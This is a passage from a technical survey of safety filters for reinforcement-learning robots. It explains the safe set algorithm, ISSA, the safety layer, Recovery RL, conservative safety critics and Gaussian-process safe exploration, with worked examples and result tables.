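The user first writes a function $\phi_0$ that is positive exactly when the robot breaks the rule. For a robot that must stay at least $x_{\min}$ from an obstacle, $\phi_0=x_{\min}-x$, where $x$ is the current distance. This function is not enough for a filter because it ignores speed. The motors also have no immediate effect on the function's rate of change, $-\dot x$, because they control only the robot's acceleration.

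Liu and Tomizuka therefore add time derivatives of $\phi_0$ to form the safety index:

$$\phi=\phi_0^*+k_1\dot\phi_0+\dots+k_n\phi_0^{(n)}$$

The term $\phi_0^*$ must be positive in the same states as $\phi_0$ but may have a different shape, for example $x_{\min}^2-x^2$. The sum must include enough derivatives for the action to affect $\dot\phi$ directly. The roots of $1+k_1z+\dots+k_nz^n=0$ must all be negative real numbers, which prevents the robot from overshooting the limit.

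With one derivative and $\phi_0^*=\phi_0$, the last condition means that $k$ is positive. The requirement $\phi\le0$ then becomes $\dot\phi_0\le-\phi_0/k$, so the robot must approach the limit more slowly as it gets closer. If $k$ is 2 seconds, the robot may approach at no more than 2 m/s when it is 4 m from the limit, and no more than 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m away. The remaining gap shrinks exponentially and never becomes negative.

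Liu and Tomizuka proved that if the motors have unlimited strength, there is always an action that stops $\phi$ from rising above zero. A robot that always takes such actions never leaves the set of states where both $\phi\le0$ and $\phi_0\le0$.

### How it differs from a barrier function

The filter replaces the policy's action with the nearest one that satisfies

$$\dot\phi\le-m\quad\text{whenever}\quad\phi\ge0$$

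where $m$ is a constant. With the sign reversed to match, a barrier function requires $\dot\phi\le-\alpha\phi$ in every state. Suppose $\phi=-2$, so the robot is safe. A barrier filter with $\alpha=1$ per second already limits how fast the index may rise, to 2 per second, while the safe set algorithm imposes no limit yet. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPARK*, a benchmark for humanoid robot safety, note that a barrier filter can therefore change the policy's action even when the robot is in no danger.

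The two conditions also differ once the robot is in danger. If $\phi=2$ and $m=0.5$ per second, the safe set algorithm brings the robot back to $\phi=0$ within 4 seconds. The barrier condition lets $\phi$ decrease more slowly as it shrinks, so it guarantees that the robot gets ever closer to the safe set but not that it reaches it.

### Choosing the index from physical limits

Real motors have limits, so a badly chosen index can require more braking than the robot can deliver. Zhao and colleagues use an index of the form

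$$\phi=\xi+x_{\min}^n-x^n-k\dot x$$

for each obstacle and take the largest value. Here $\xi$ is a small margin, and $n$ and $k$ are positive numbers the designer must choose so that a safe action always exists.

The hardest case is a robot heading straight for the obstacle at its top relative speed $v_{\max}$. If it brakes as hard as it can, with deceleration $b$, the index changes at the rate

$$\dot\phi=n\,x^{n-1}v_{\max}-k\,b$$

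This must not be positive anywhere the index is at or above zero. The farthest such point satisfies $x^n=\xi+x_{\min}^n+kv_{\max}$, and substituting it gives the design rule:

$$\frac{n\,(\xi+x_{\min}^n+kv_{\max})^{\frac{n-1}{n}}}{k}\ \le\ \frac{b}{v_{\max}}$$

The rule contains no masses, joint angles or motor equations. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues present this as a way to avoid the scaling problem of filters that need explicit equations.

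With $n=1$ the rule is $k\ge v_{\max}/b$. A car with a top speed of 10 m/s and brakes of 5 m/s² needs $k=2$ seconds. If we ignore the margins, its index is positive whenever the wall is closer than the distance the car covers in 2 seconds. At 10 m/s that distance is 20 m, but the car can stop in 10 m. The formula is simple, but it rules out many states from which the car could still stop.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar trade-off in simulation. For one unsafe state, an index based on distance alone left the robot with no safe action. Adding the speed term made some actions safe, and a larger $k$ made more of them safe. But a larger $k$ also made the filter intervene earlier and lowered the reward, so they recommend the smallest $k$ that satisfies the rule.

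### Finding a safe action by querying the simulator

A simulator gives the filter no equations to put into a quadratic programme, but it can test any single action. The implicit safe set algorithm (ISSA) simulates one step, computes the index of the resulting state and then restores the simulator to where it was. If $f$ is the simulator, an action $a$ passes when

$$\phi(f(s,a))\le\max\{\phi(s)-m,\ 0\}$$

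If the policy's action fails the test, ISSA searches for a replacement with a procedure called adaptive momentum boundary approximation (AdamBA):

1. It draws several random directions in the space of actions, starting from the policy's action.
2. It moves along each direction in steps that double in length until it finds a safe action. It drops any direction that leaves the range of the motors.
3. Along each remaining direction, it repeatedly halves the interval between the last unsafe action and the first safe one, until it has located the boundary to within a chosen tolerance.
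4. It returns the safe action closest to the policy's.

If the random directions all miss the safe actions, ISSA tests a grid of actions, making the grid finer until it finds a safe one. It then searches along the line between this action and the policy's action for a safe action at the boundary.

This fallback always succeeds in finite time if the set of safe actions contains a small cube, because a fine enough grid must have a point inside that cube. But the action it finds is not guaranteed to be the nearest safe one, and the number of grid points can grow exponentially with the number of motors.

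### Time steps and the convergence trigger

The design rule above assumes that the filter can react instantly. Real controllers hold each action for a short time, and the index can rise during that time. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this on a simple wheeled robot with a time step of 0.01 seconds. When the filter chose actions that were safe only for an instant, the index jumped to a large positive value partway through the run. When the filter instead checked the state at the end of the full step, the index fell steadily below zero.

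Their rule for discrete time sets $n=1$ and makes the margin $\xi$ larger than the distance the robot can close in one step. It also requires a positive decrease $m$, so that a robot that starts in danger returns to safety. With a time step of $\Delta t$, the designer chooses $k$ and a constant $m_0$ such that

$$\frac{m_0/\Delta t+v_{\max}}{k}\ \le\ \min\{b,\ a_{\max}\},\qquad m=m_0|\cos\theta|$$

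where $a_{\max}$ is the strongest acceleration and $\theta$ is the angle between the robot's heading and the direction of the obstacle.

A robot that circles an obstacle has $\cos\theta=0$, so the required decrease is zero and the robot can keep circling in the danger zone forever. Zhao and colleagues prevent this with a convergence trigger, which takes over when $\phi>0$ and $|\cos\theta|$ is close to zero. Below half the robot's top speed, the trigger picks a safe action that accelerates the robot if it is heading away from the obstacle and brakes it if it is heading toward the obstacle. At higher speeds, the trigger picks one that turns the robot sharply enough to break out of the circle. The proof relies on the robot reaching half its top speed within a fixed number of steps, which is easier to see when the robot accelerates than when it brakes.

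### What the theorems promise and assume

The first theorem guarantees that, in continuous time, a robot starting in the set where $\phi\le0$ and $\phi_0\le0$ never leaves it. The second extends this guarantee to discrete time and adds that, with the trigger, a robot outside the set reaches it within a finite number of steps. Both proofs show that the design rule always leaves at least one safe action and that the search always finds one.

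The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The dynamics are deterministic. Zhao and colleagues expect that the method can handle randomness but leave this to future work.
- The robot and the obstacles are circles in a plane.
- The robot can produce any combination of relative acceleration and turning rate within its limits, whatever state it is in.
- At most one obstacle is close enough to matter at any moment.
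- In discrete time, the time step is short enough, and acceleration and turning rate stay constant during it.

Zhao and colleagues describe these assumptions as easy to meet in practice. That is plausible for a small wheeled robot in open space, but much less so for a legged robot, which cannot brake at full strength while its feet are in the air, or for any robot in a crowd.

### Results in Safety Gym

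Zhao and colleagues combined ISSA with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm without safety constraints, and tested it in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. A point-shaped robot with two controls had to reach goals or push a box to them while avoiding either hazards (forbidden areas on the ground) or pillars (solid obstacles).

They compared it with PPO alone and three safe methods: PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, the trust-region method constrained policy optimization (CPO), and a safety layer that corrects actions using a learned linear model of the cost. The Lagrangian method and CPO had a cost limit of zero. The table gives each method's final reward, followed by its cost rate over all of training, both as multiples of PPO's. The results are averages over five random seeds.

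| Task (obstacle size) | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Safety layer | ISSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 1 hazard (0.05) | 1.00 / 0.86 | 1.01 / 0.94 | 1.04 / 1.11 | 1.08 / 0 |
| Goal, 4 hazards (0.05) | 0.98 / 0.80 | 1.02 / 0.68 | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.96 / 0 |
| Goal, 1 hazard (0.15) | 1.09 / 0.76 | 1.01 / 0.40 | 1.02 / 1.05 | 1.01 / 0 |
| Goal, 4 hazards (0.15) | 0.95 / 0.65 | 0.93 / 0.30 | 1.04 / 1.06 | 0.90 / 0 |
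| Goal, 1 pillar (0.15) | 0.97 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.49 | 1.02 / 1.06 | 1.06 / 0 |
| Goal, 4 pillars (0.15) | 1.04 / 0.16 | 1.06 / 0.22 | 1.09 / 0.78 | 0.97 / 0 |
| Push, 1 hazard (0.15) | 1.12 / 0.38 | 0.87 / 0.23 | 1.11 / 0.61 | 0.84 / 0 |
| Push, 4 hazards (0.15) | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.76 / 0.39 | 0.91 / 1.21 | 0.73 / 0 |

ISSA had no violations in any task, even during training, while every other method had violations in every task. Its reward averaged 95% of the three safe methods' reward, with a standard deviation of 9% across tasks. In a goal task with a single obstacle, ISSA earned slightly more reward than plain PPO, but it did worse when the robot had to push a box. In the pushing task with one hazard, it earned only 75% as much as PPO-Lagrangian.

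In a separate test of the convergence trigger, Zhao and colleagues started robots in an unsafe state 20 times. With ISSA and the trigger, the robots always reached a safe state within 100 steps, whereas the cost under plain PPO fluctuated without settling.

ISSA's zero violations are impressive, but the conditions were favourable. Its predictions were exact because it queried the same physics simulator in which the robot was training. A simulator's predictions for a real robot would contain errors, which the theorems do not account for.

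### The cost of the search

Zhao and colleagues also tested Doggo, a four-legged robot with 12 controls and an 80-dimensional state, on the goal task with one hazard of size 0.15. ISSA again had no violations, and it earned the highest reward of all the methods. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO earned far less than plain PPO. ISSA's results suggest that it can work even when the conditions of its proof are not met, since Doggo probably cannot produce every acceleration and turning rate on demand.

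Each intervention requires many simulated steps. Zhao and colleagues report the time this took rather than the number of simulator queries, averaged over 200 searches without parallel computing:

| Robot | Directions searched | Time per search | Searches in which a random direction found a safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 2 controls | 3 | 0.023 s | 96.2% |
| Point, 2 controls | 10 (used in the tests) | 0.076 s | 100% |
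| Doggo, 12 controls | 3 | 0.068 s | 80.2% |
| Doggo, 12 controls | 20 (used in the tests) | 0.461 s | 98.1% |
| Doggo, 12 controls | 100 | 2.190 s | 100% |

Simulation took about 98% of the computing time. If each direction takes ten queries, Doggo's 20 directions require 200 simulated steps to choose one real action. Searching fewer directions is faster, but the replacement action is then further from the one the policy proposed. On the goal task with four large hazards, the point robot's reward was 26% lower with 3 directions than with 10, and using more than 10 did not raise it further.

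The search needed only twice as many directions with 12 controls as with 2. But at 0.46 seconds per search, the filter is too slow for a real walking robot, which may need dozens of new commands per second. The directions are independent, so a computer can search them in parallel. Zhao and colleagues tried this on an artificial problem in which the safe share of the actions halved with each added control. The computing time stayed almost constant as they increased the number of directions exponentially, although this requires hardware that can run all the simulations at once.

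### Replacing the simulator with a learned model

Engineers often have recordings of how a robot moves but no accurate simulator. Zhao, He and Liu (2022), in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*, adapted ISSA to this case. Their method, the uncertainty-aware implicit safe set algorithm (UAISSA), learns all of the dynamics with a Gaussian process, whereas RL-CBF learned only the missing part. An action passes only if a cautious estimate of the next index, based on the prediction $\mu(s,a)$ and its uncertainty $\sigma(s,a)$, is low enough:

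$$\phi(\mu(s,a))+L\,\beta\,\sigma(s,a)\ <\ \max\{\phi(s)-m,\ 0\}$$

Here $L$ limits how fast the index can change with the state, and $\beta$ sets the width of the confidence band.

A guarantee for every state requires data from every region of the state space. UAISSA therefore divides the space into a grid and finds, at each grid point, an action that clearly slows the approach to danger. If the grid is too coarse for the model's uncertainty, the algorithm makes it finer and starts again. Once the grid is fine enough, it calculates from the data how large $k$ must be. The resulting theorem guarantees that a robot with $\phi\le0$ will still have $\phi\le0$ after the next step with probability at least $1-\delta$.

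Zhao and colleagues worked through an example with a two-jointed arm that had to avoid a wall. The arm's state has four dimensions, and they let its joints move only very slowly. With $\delta=1\%$, the method needed 2,516 samples and gave $k=2.54$. Every state they sampled had a safe action with this value, whereas many had none with an arbitrary $k=0.1$. An arm with twice as many dimensions and the same grid spacing would need about $2{,}516^2$, or 6.3 million, samples. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the grid makes UAISSA hard to scale.

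The Safety Gym version of UAISSA replaces the Gaussian process with a deep approximation that handles more data but loses the guarantee. It had about 1% of plain PPO's cost rate and 94% of its reward in one goal task, and 0.06% of the cost rate and 88% of the reward in one pushing task. However, the training data came from the first million steps of an ordinary PPO agent, which had no protection against violations. Collecting such data on a real robot could cause the accidents that the filter is meant to prevent.

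In 2022, Tianhao Wei and Liu proposed a different method, MIND (mixed integer for neural network dynamic models). It learns the dynamics with a neural network and uses an evolutionary search to design the safety function. To find the best safe action, it solves a mixed-integer programme, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. This works because a common type of neural network is linear when the set of active units is fixed, and a variable of 0 or 1 can represent whether each unit is active.

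MIND can thus find the nearest safe action according to its model, which ISSA's random search is not guaranteed to do. However, Zhao and colleagues point out in their survey that the data MIND needs grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, and that its guarantee assumes the network matches the real dynamics exactly. UAISSA's guarantee allows for error in the model.

### Humanoids and conflicting constraints

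A humanoid reaching into a cupboard has to avoid several obstacles at once, so the assumption that only one matters at a time fails. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments via Projected Safe Set Algorithm* (Chen, Sun and Liu, 2025) models the Unitree G1 humanoid as 19 spheres. Each sphere needs a safety index for every nearby obstacle and for other parts of the body, which adds up to more than 200 constraints.

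These constraints often conflict. Suppose the robot's wrist is between two shelves that are too close together for the required clearance. One index requires the wrist to move up and the other requires it to move down, so no action satisfies both, even though the robot could pull its arm out. In other cases, an arm is too bent to move its hand away fast enough, or a moving obstacle has trapped the robot and a collision is unavoidable.

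Chen and colleagues deal with such conflicts in two stages. The filter first calculates the smallest total relaxation of the constraints that makes some action possible. Among the actions that satisfy the relaxed constraints, it then picks the one closest to the original command. Because the stages are separate, the filter never increases the violation to follow the command more closely. When they combined both aims in one objective, they had to tune the balance for each task.

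An operator steered the arms of a real G1 inside a cabinet and deliberately made risky movements. The filter prevented collisions but had to relax some constraints to do so. Chen and colleagues state that once the filter relaxes a constraint, they can no longer bound the violation and no safety guarantee holds.

This work also returns to explicit equations. It assumes that each joint accurately follows its commanded velocity and leaves out the legs' dynamics. Sun and colleagues, from the same group, say that model-free methods based on data have not ensured safety for complex robots.

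The benchmark compares five filters on a simulated G1. A score of 1 means the robot never entered the safety distance around an obstacle. Across the eight tasks, the safe set algorithm scored between 0.34 and 0.90, and barrier functions scored between 0.24 and 0.98. Barrier functions did better on five tasks and the safe set algorithm on the other three, all of which had moving obstacles. No filter scored 1 on any task.

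## Learning from data which actions are safe

Most robots have no trusted equations of motion and no simulator accurate enough to test every action in advance, but data are easier to get. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) point out in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* that industrial systems such as data-centre cooling already produce logs of actions and their results, even if nobody could write down the rules the operators followed. Engineers can also cause collisions deliberately, as Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) did in *Recovery RL* by steering robots toward the nearest obstacle to collect examples before training began. They add that when a robot sees through a camera, it is often impossible to describe the dynamics and constraints exactly, which leaves learning as the only option.

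A filter trained on data can recognise only dangers that resemble those in its data. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) accept this limitation in *Learning to be Safe*. Their agent has to try unsafe actions in a first phase of training so that it can avoid them in a second. Most learned filters also lack a proof of safety. A few methods have one, but they explore very cautiously and their authors have tested them only on small systems.

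### The safety layer: predicting the next cost

Dalal and colleagues learn only how the action affects the next cost and leave the rest of the dynamics alone. Their model is linear in the action:

$$C_{t+1}\ \approx\ C_t+g(s)^\top a$$

A small neural network takes the state and outputs the vector $g(s)$, which describes how strongly each motor raises or lowers the cost. The safety layer then replaces the policy's action with the nearest one whose predicted cost is within the limit $w$. Because the model is linear, the answer is a formula:

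$$a=a_{\text{policy}}-\lambda\,g(s),\qquad \lambda=\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{C_t+g(s)^\top a_{\text{policy}}-w}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\Big\}$$

Suppose the cost is the speed of a four-legged robot, which is moving at 1.4 m/s and must not exceed 1.5 m/s. The robot has one control for its front legs and one for its rear legs. The policy proposes $(0.8,\ 0.5)$ and the network outputs $g=(0.3,\ 0.1)$. The predicted speed is $1.4+0.24+0.05=1.69$ m/s, which is 0.19 too high. Since $g^\top g=0.1$, $\lambda$ is 1.9, and the layer changes the action to $(0.23,\ 0.31)$, which lowers the predicted speed to 1.5 m/s.

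An error in $g$ leads directly to a violation. If the front legs add 0.5 m/s per unit of control instead of the estimated 0.3, the corrected action produces a speed of 1.55 m/s. The layer sets the predicted speed exactly at the limit, so even a small underestimate of $g$ puts the robot over it.

The formula also assumes that at most one constraint needs a correction at a time. With several constraints, the layer computes $\lambda$ for each and applies only the largest correction, which could push a robot in a corner away from one wall and into the other. Dalal and colleagues did not see this problem in their tests, and suggest treating the distance to the nearest of several walls as a single constraint.

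The network learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, each of which ended if the object broke a constraint. In two of the four simulated tasks, a ball had to follow a target inside a line segment or a cube. In the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target between walls. With the safety layer, the agent broke no constraints in any of the ten runs of each task. The same learning algorithm with a penalty near the walls instead of the layer broke many, at all six penalty margins tested. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept hitting walls and starting over.

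When Dalal and colleagues collected data by holding one random action fixed for a whole episode, the network predicted costs more accurately, but the safety layer worked less well. They conclude that varied data matters more than low prediction error.

The spaceship has inertia, so a filter that predicts only one step ahead could act too late. Dalal and colleagues therefore started the corrections a short distance from the walls, 5% of the corridor's width. This was enough for a slow spaceship, but the method doesn't provide a way to calculate how large the gap must be. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested the layer on harder problems in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*. A simulated four-legged robot exceeded its speed limit of 1.5 m/s on 12.7% of steps after training, and a drone left its permitted area on 18.8%. The researchers attribute these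 violations to errors in the linear model and to predicting only one step ahead.

### Lyapunov projection: sharing out a cost budget

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, extended the safety layer from the next cost to the total cost of an episode. They use a Lyapunov function, which in this setting is an upper bound $L(s)$ on the cost still to come. At every state it must satisfy

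$$L(s)\ \ge\ C(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[L(s')]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. In words, the bound must cover the present cost plus whatever the bound will be afterwards. If this holds everywhere, the expected total cost from the starting state is at most $L(s_0)$, so a policy is within the budget $d$ when $L(s_0)\le d$. One limit on a whole episode has become a separate condition on each state, which a filter can check.

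In practice the method compares each new action with the one the previous policy would have taken. The new action may raise the expected future cost by at most

$$\epsilon=(1-\gamma)\,\big(d-J_C(\pi_{\text{old}})\big)$$

Suppose the budget is 10, the old policy has an expected cost of 6, and $\gamma=0.99$. Each action may add up to 0.04 to the expected cost. Over an endless episode, the discounted additions total at most $0.04/(1-0.99)=4$, which is the remaining budget.

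A neural network estimates the future cost, and the filter replaces this estimate with a linear approximation around the old action. The filter then corrects the policy's action with the same kind of formula as the safety layer. Both the network and the linear approximation can introduce errors, and the approximation is worse when the new action is far from the old one. The method also needs a first policy that is already within the budget. Even without errors, the method guarantees a limit only on the expected total cost, not on the cost of each step.

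Chow and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to run under a speed limit, stay inside a region or collect objects while avoiding bombs. The method's cost quickly settled below the limit, while the cost under a Lagrange multiplier kept fluctuating around it. In a navigation task, where the cost was the energy of collisions and the limit was 100 per episode, every method they tried, including their own, ended above the limit. They attribute this to errors in the learned functions, randomness in the task and a limit that was too strict.

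They nevertheless put one of the learned policies on a real Fetch robot, which drove 500 metres through an office with narrow corridors and people walking around. It avoided obstacles, and sometimes stood still when it found no clear way through. It also wobbled, which it had not done in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped.

### Conservative safety critics: drawing actions until one passes

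Many tasks have no smooth cost to predict. A robot has either fallen or it has not. For such cases a safety critic estimates the probability that an action will lead to failure at some later time, with distant failures discounted:

$$Q_C(s,a)=c+(1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_C(s',a')\big]$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the state is a failure and 0 otherwise, and $a'$ is the agent's next action. Under this equation, a failure raises the critic's output for the states that led to it, and the discount factor $\gamma$ determines how far back this effect reaches. If a fall is certain in 20 steps, the critic should output 0.82 with $\gamma=0.99$, but only 0.01 with $\gamma=0.8$.

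A critic fails to block an unsafe action when it underestimates the risk, which is most likely for actions that are rare in the data. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains the critic to overestimate risk. It adds a term to the critic's training objective that raises the risk estimate for actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the data. If the policy starts choosing actions unlike those in the data, the critic rates them as riskier than it would from the data alone. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), a method for self-driving cars, uses a simpler safeguard against underestimates, taking the larger of two critics' estimates.

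The agent draws an action from its policy, and the critic estimates the action's risk. If the risk is above a threshold, the agent draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, the agent takes the least risky one it has drawn. The filter therefore always lets the agent act, but it can allow an action that the critic rates as dangerous.

The threshold equals $(1-\gamma)$ times the difference between the allowed failure rate and the failure rate in the last batch of episodes. Chow and colleagues use the same rule to share out a budget. With $\gamma=0.99$, an allowed rate of 3% and a recent rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If the agent has recently failed more often than allowed, the threshold is negative and no true probability is low enough to pass.

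Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure rate of each new policy is at most

$$\chi+\zeta-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\sqrt{2D}\,\gamma M}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\chi$ is the allowed rate, $\zeta$ is the sampling error, $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate, $D$ limits how far the policy may change in one update, and $M$ is the largest average effect of the new policy's actions on the risk in any state. The bound falls as the critic becomes more cautious, which is the main point of the theorem. As a number it can be very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$, $D=0.01$ and $M=0.01$, the last term alone is 14, and a probability cannot exceed 1. The critic would have to overestimate by 0.14 on average just to cancel that term.

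The tests covered two mazes with traps, two tasks in which a robot arm pushed a block, and a simulated Laikago, a four-legged robot that had to walk without falling. The method reduced the rate of failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods for safe exploration, at a similar or higher reward. Failures continued even when the allowed rate was zero. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute this to the critic's errors early in training, which their theory cannot account for precisely. In the Laikago task, all the methods also began with a controller that could already keep the robot standing.

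### Recovery RL: handing control to a second policy

Sampling again from the same policy helps little when none of the actions it proposes are safe. Thananjeyan and colleagues train a task policy to maximize reward without regard to safety, and a separate recovery policy only to reduce the critic's estimate of risk. When the critic rates the task policy's proposed action above a risk threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

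Both the critic and the recovery policy first train on recorded violations. In one task, a simulated gripper had to pull a block out from among others without toppling any. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected 20,000 steps of data by steering the gripper toward the block with random disturbances, although 1,000 steps worked about as well. Performance was much worse without this initial training.

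What the task policy learns from an intervention mattered just as much. Suppose it proposes to push forward, but the recovery policy pulls back instead. Recovery RL records the result as the outcome of pushing forward, so the task policy learns that this proposal makes no progress. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task because it kept proposing the same unsafe actions. RL-CBF instead learns from the actions the robot actually took.

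Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with other methods by the number of successes per violation. In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method. They also tested it on a real da Vinci surgical robot, which had to move its tool to within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera. There it did three times better, with three runs per method. A method can also raise this score by completing more tasks, so a high score does not necessarily mean few violations.

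Critic errors can cause a violation by delaying the switch to the recovery policy or by misleading the recovery policy itself. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had detected the danger but the robot failed to escape it. Thananjeyan and colleagues see some promise in this, since a human could take over when the critic detects danger. In the two block tasks, a recovery policy that planned with a learned model of the dynamics did much better than one that relied on the critic alone. They suspect that planning compensates for some of the critic's errors.

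Zhang and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that the two policies have different objectives, so the agent can get stuck at the edge of the safe region while one policy moves it forward and the other moves it back.

### The unrolling safety layer: improving the action step by step

Zhang and colleagues proposed the unrolling safety layer, which avoids this conflict by starting from the policy's action and changing it gradually. If the critic's estimate is above a threshold $\epsilon$, the layer moves the action in the direction that lowers the estimate fastest:

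$$a\ \leftarrow\ a-\frac{0.05}{Z}\,\nabla_a Q_C(s,a)$$

The number $Z$ is the largest component of the gradient, so no control changes by more than 0.05 in one step. The layer stops when the estimate reaches the threshold or after 20 steps, which are enough to take a control from full strength to zero.

Dalal and colleagues had tried a similar search before they settled on their linear model. They reported that it did correct unsafe actions, but it was slow, its step sizes needed careful tuning, and it could stop at a poor solution. Zhang and colleagues reduce the last problem by also training the policy itself with a penalty on risky actions, so the search starts close to a good answer. Their test on the four-legged robot with a speed limit shows how much this matters:

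| Version | Steps over the speed limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in training and corrections | 0.63% | 966 |
| Penalty in training only | 5.05% | 1,016 |
| Corrections only | 38.87% | 989 |
| Neither | 95.34% | 1,382 |

With corrections alone, the policy kept proposing to run at full speed, and the search often failed to find a safe action from there.

The final policies broke the rules on 0% to 0.85% of steps in tasks with the legged robot, a balancing pole, a drone, a robot arm and a car. With the layer, choosing an action took 2.5 milliseconds, about five times as long as without it. That is fast enough for a walking robot, whereas ISSA's simulator search is too slow.

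The corrections lower the critic's estimate of the danger, but they may not lower the danger itself. If the estimate is too low, the layer leaves an unsafe action uncorrected, and if its slope is wrong, the layer can make a safe action unsafe. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues note that a formal guarantee would require a perfect critic, and that it is hard to prove a critic is perfect.

### Growing a region of attraction

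A learned filter can be proven safe if the learning algorithm tracks its uncertainty and never goes beyond what the data support. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) applied this approach to a robot with a fixed controller. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) extended it to a controller that improves during learning.

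They define safety as the ability to recover. A policy's region of attraction is a forward-invariant safe set of states from which the system always returns to a goal state, such as a pendulum standing upright, without leaving the set. To find it, they use a classical Lyapunov function $v(s)$, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If every step from a state with $v(s)\le c$ lowers $v$, those states form a region of attraction, because $v$ keeps falling as the system moves toward the goal.

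The true dynamics are partly unknown, so a Gaussian process predicts the next state with a mean $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$. The algorithm starts with a policy that is safe in some small region and repeats the following steps:

1. It adjusts the policy to improve its performance.
2. At each point of a grid over the state space, it checks whether $v$ falls even under the least favourable plausible prediction:

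$$v(\mu)+L_v\,\beta\,\sigma\ <\ v(s)-L\,\tau$$

3. It finds the largest $c$ for which all grid points with $v(s)\le c$ pass. This gives the new region.
4. It looks for the action inside the region whose result is most uncertain but certain enough to stay inside, tries it, and adds the result to the data.

In the check, $L_v$ limits how fast $v$ can change between states, $\beta$ sets the width of the confidence band, $\tau$ is the grid spacing, and $L$ limits how much the decrease in $v$ can differ between neighbouring states. With $L=3$ and $\tau=0.01$, $v$ must fall by more than 0.03 at each grid point to guarantee that it falls everywhere in between. More data reduce $\sigma$, so more points pass the check and the region grows.

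Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated region always lies inside the true one and no experiment takes the system out of it. After finitely many measurements, an idealised version of the algorithm also explores at least as much as one that starts from the same place and already knows, to a chosen accuracy, the effects of actions in its safe set.

The proof requires that:

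- the dynamics are deterministic and the agent can observe the whole state, with only limited measurement noise
- small changes in the state or action have only small effects, with a known bound
- the unknown part of the dynamics is smooth in the sense of the Gaussian process, again with a known bound
- someone supplies the Lyapunov function and the first safe policy

The smoothness bound is the hardest assumption to justify. It determines how wide the confidence band must be, but nobody can get it directly from the data. It also excludes abrupt events such as a foot hitting the ground.

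The experiment used a simulated pendulum with two state variables and one motor too weak to lift it once it leaned too far. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the safe region was considerably larger, the policy performed much better, and the pendulum had never fallen. Berkenkamp and colleagues found the theoretical confidence band too cautious, so they fixed $\beta$ at 2. As in RL-CBF, this gives high confidence only at each state separately. The grid also limits the method to small systems, as it does in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

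### Going only where there is a way back

A planetary rover can predict fairly well which square of its map a move will lead to, but it does not know which squares are too steep. *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs using Gaussian Processes* (Wachi, Sui and colleagues, 2018) models the safety of each square with a Gaussian process, which uses measurements from some squares to estimate the safety of similar ones. The agent enters a square only if a pessimistic estimate of the square's safety is acceptable and the agent can reach the square through other safe squares and get back.

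The last condition rules out traps. The flat floor of a crater may be safe, and the rover may be able to roll down to it, but if the slope is too steep to climb, the rover can never leave. A filter that checked only whether each square is safe would allow the rover to enter the crater.

The agent must also decide which safe squares to visit. The 2018 method prioritises those that would reveal the most about the reward the agent can achieve. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) introduces SNO-MDP, in which the agent first expands the region it can certify as safe and then maximises its reward inside that region. Separating these steps allows Wachi and Sui to prove that the agent stays safe and that its reward is near-optimal, both with high probability.

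These guarantees again depend on the Gaussian process describing the terrain well and on a starting area that the agent knows to be safe. The agent also needs to know where each move leads. Zhao and colleagues list both methods as working with black-box dynamics, since a function that returns the next state is enough. The experiments used artificial maps and real terrain data from Mars. The approach does not carry over easily to walking robots, because they move through a continuous space with dozens of dimensions, while a map has a finite number of squares.

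### Safety from camera images

A 64 by 64 pixel colour image contains 12,288 numbers, far too many for a grid or a Gaussian process of this kind. In *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023) first train a world model, a set of neural networks that imitates the environment. One network compresses each image into a short list of numbers $z$, called the latent state. Others predict the next latent state, the reward, and whether the robot is breaking a rule.

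They then train a function $B(z)$ to behave like a barrier function, positive for latent states that the model considers safe and negative for the rest. Along the trajectories that the world model generates, it should satisfy

$$B(z_{t+1})-B(z_t)+\alpha B(z_{t+1})\ >\ 0$$

With $\alpha=1$, a positive $B$ may fall by at most half in one step, the same rule the braking car followed with $\eta=0.5$. Zhan and colleagues penalise the policy during training whenever the condition fails, rather than using $B$ to filter actions, so the policy learns to keep its distance from danger. Much of this training takes place inside the world model, where a collision does no damage.

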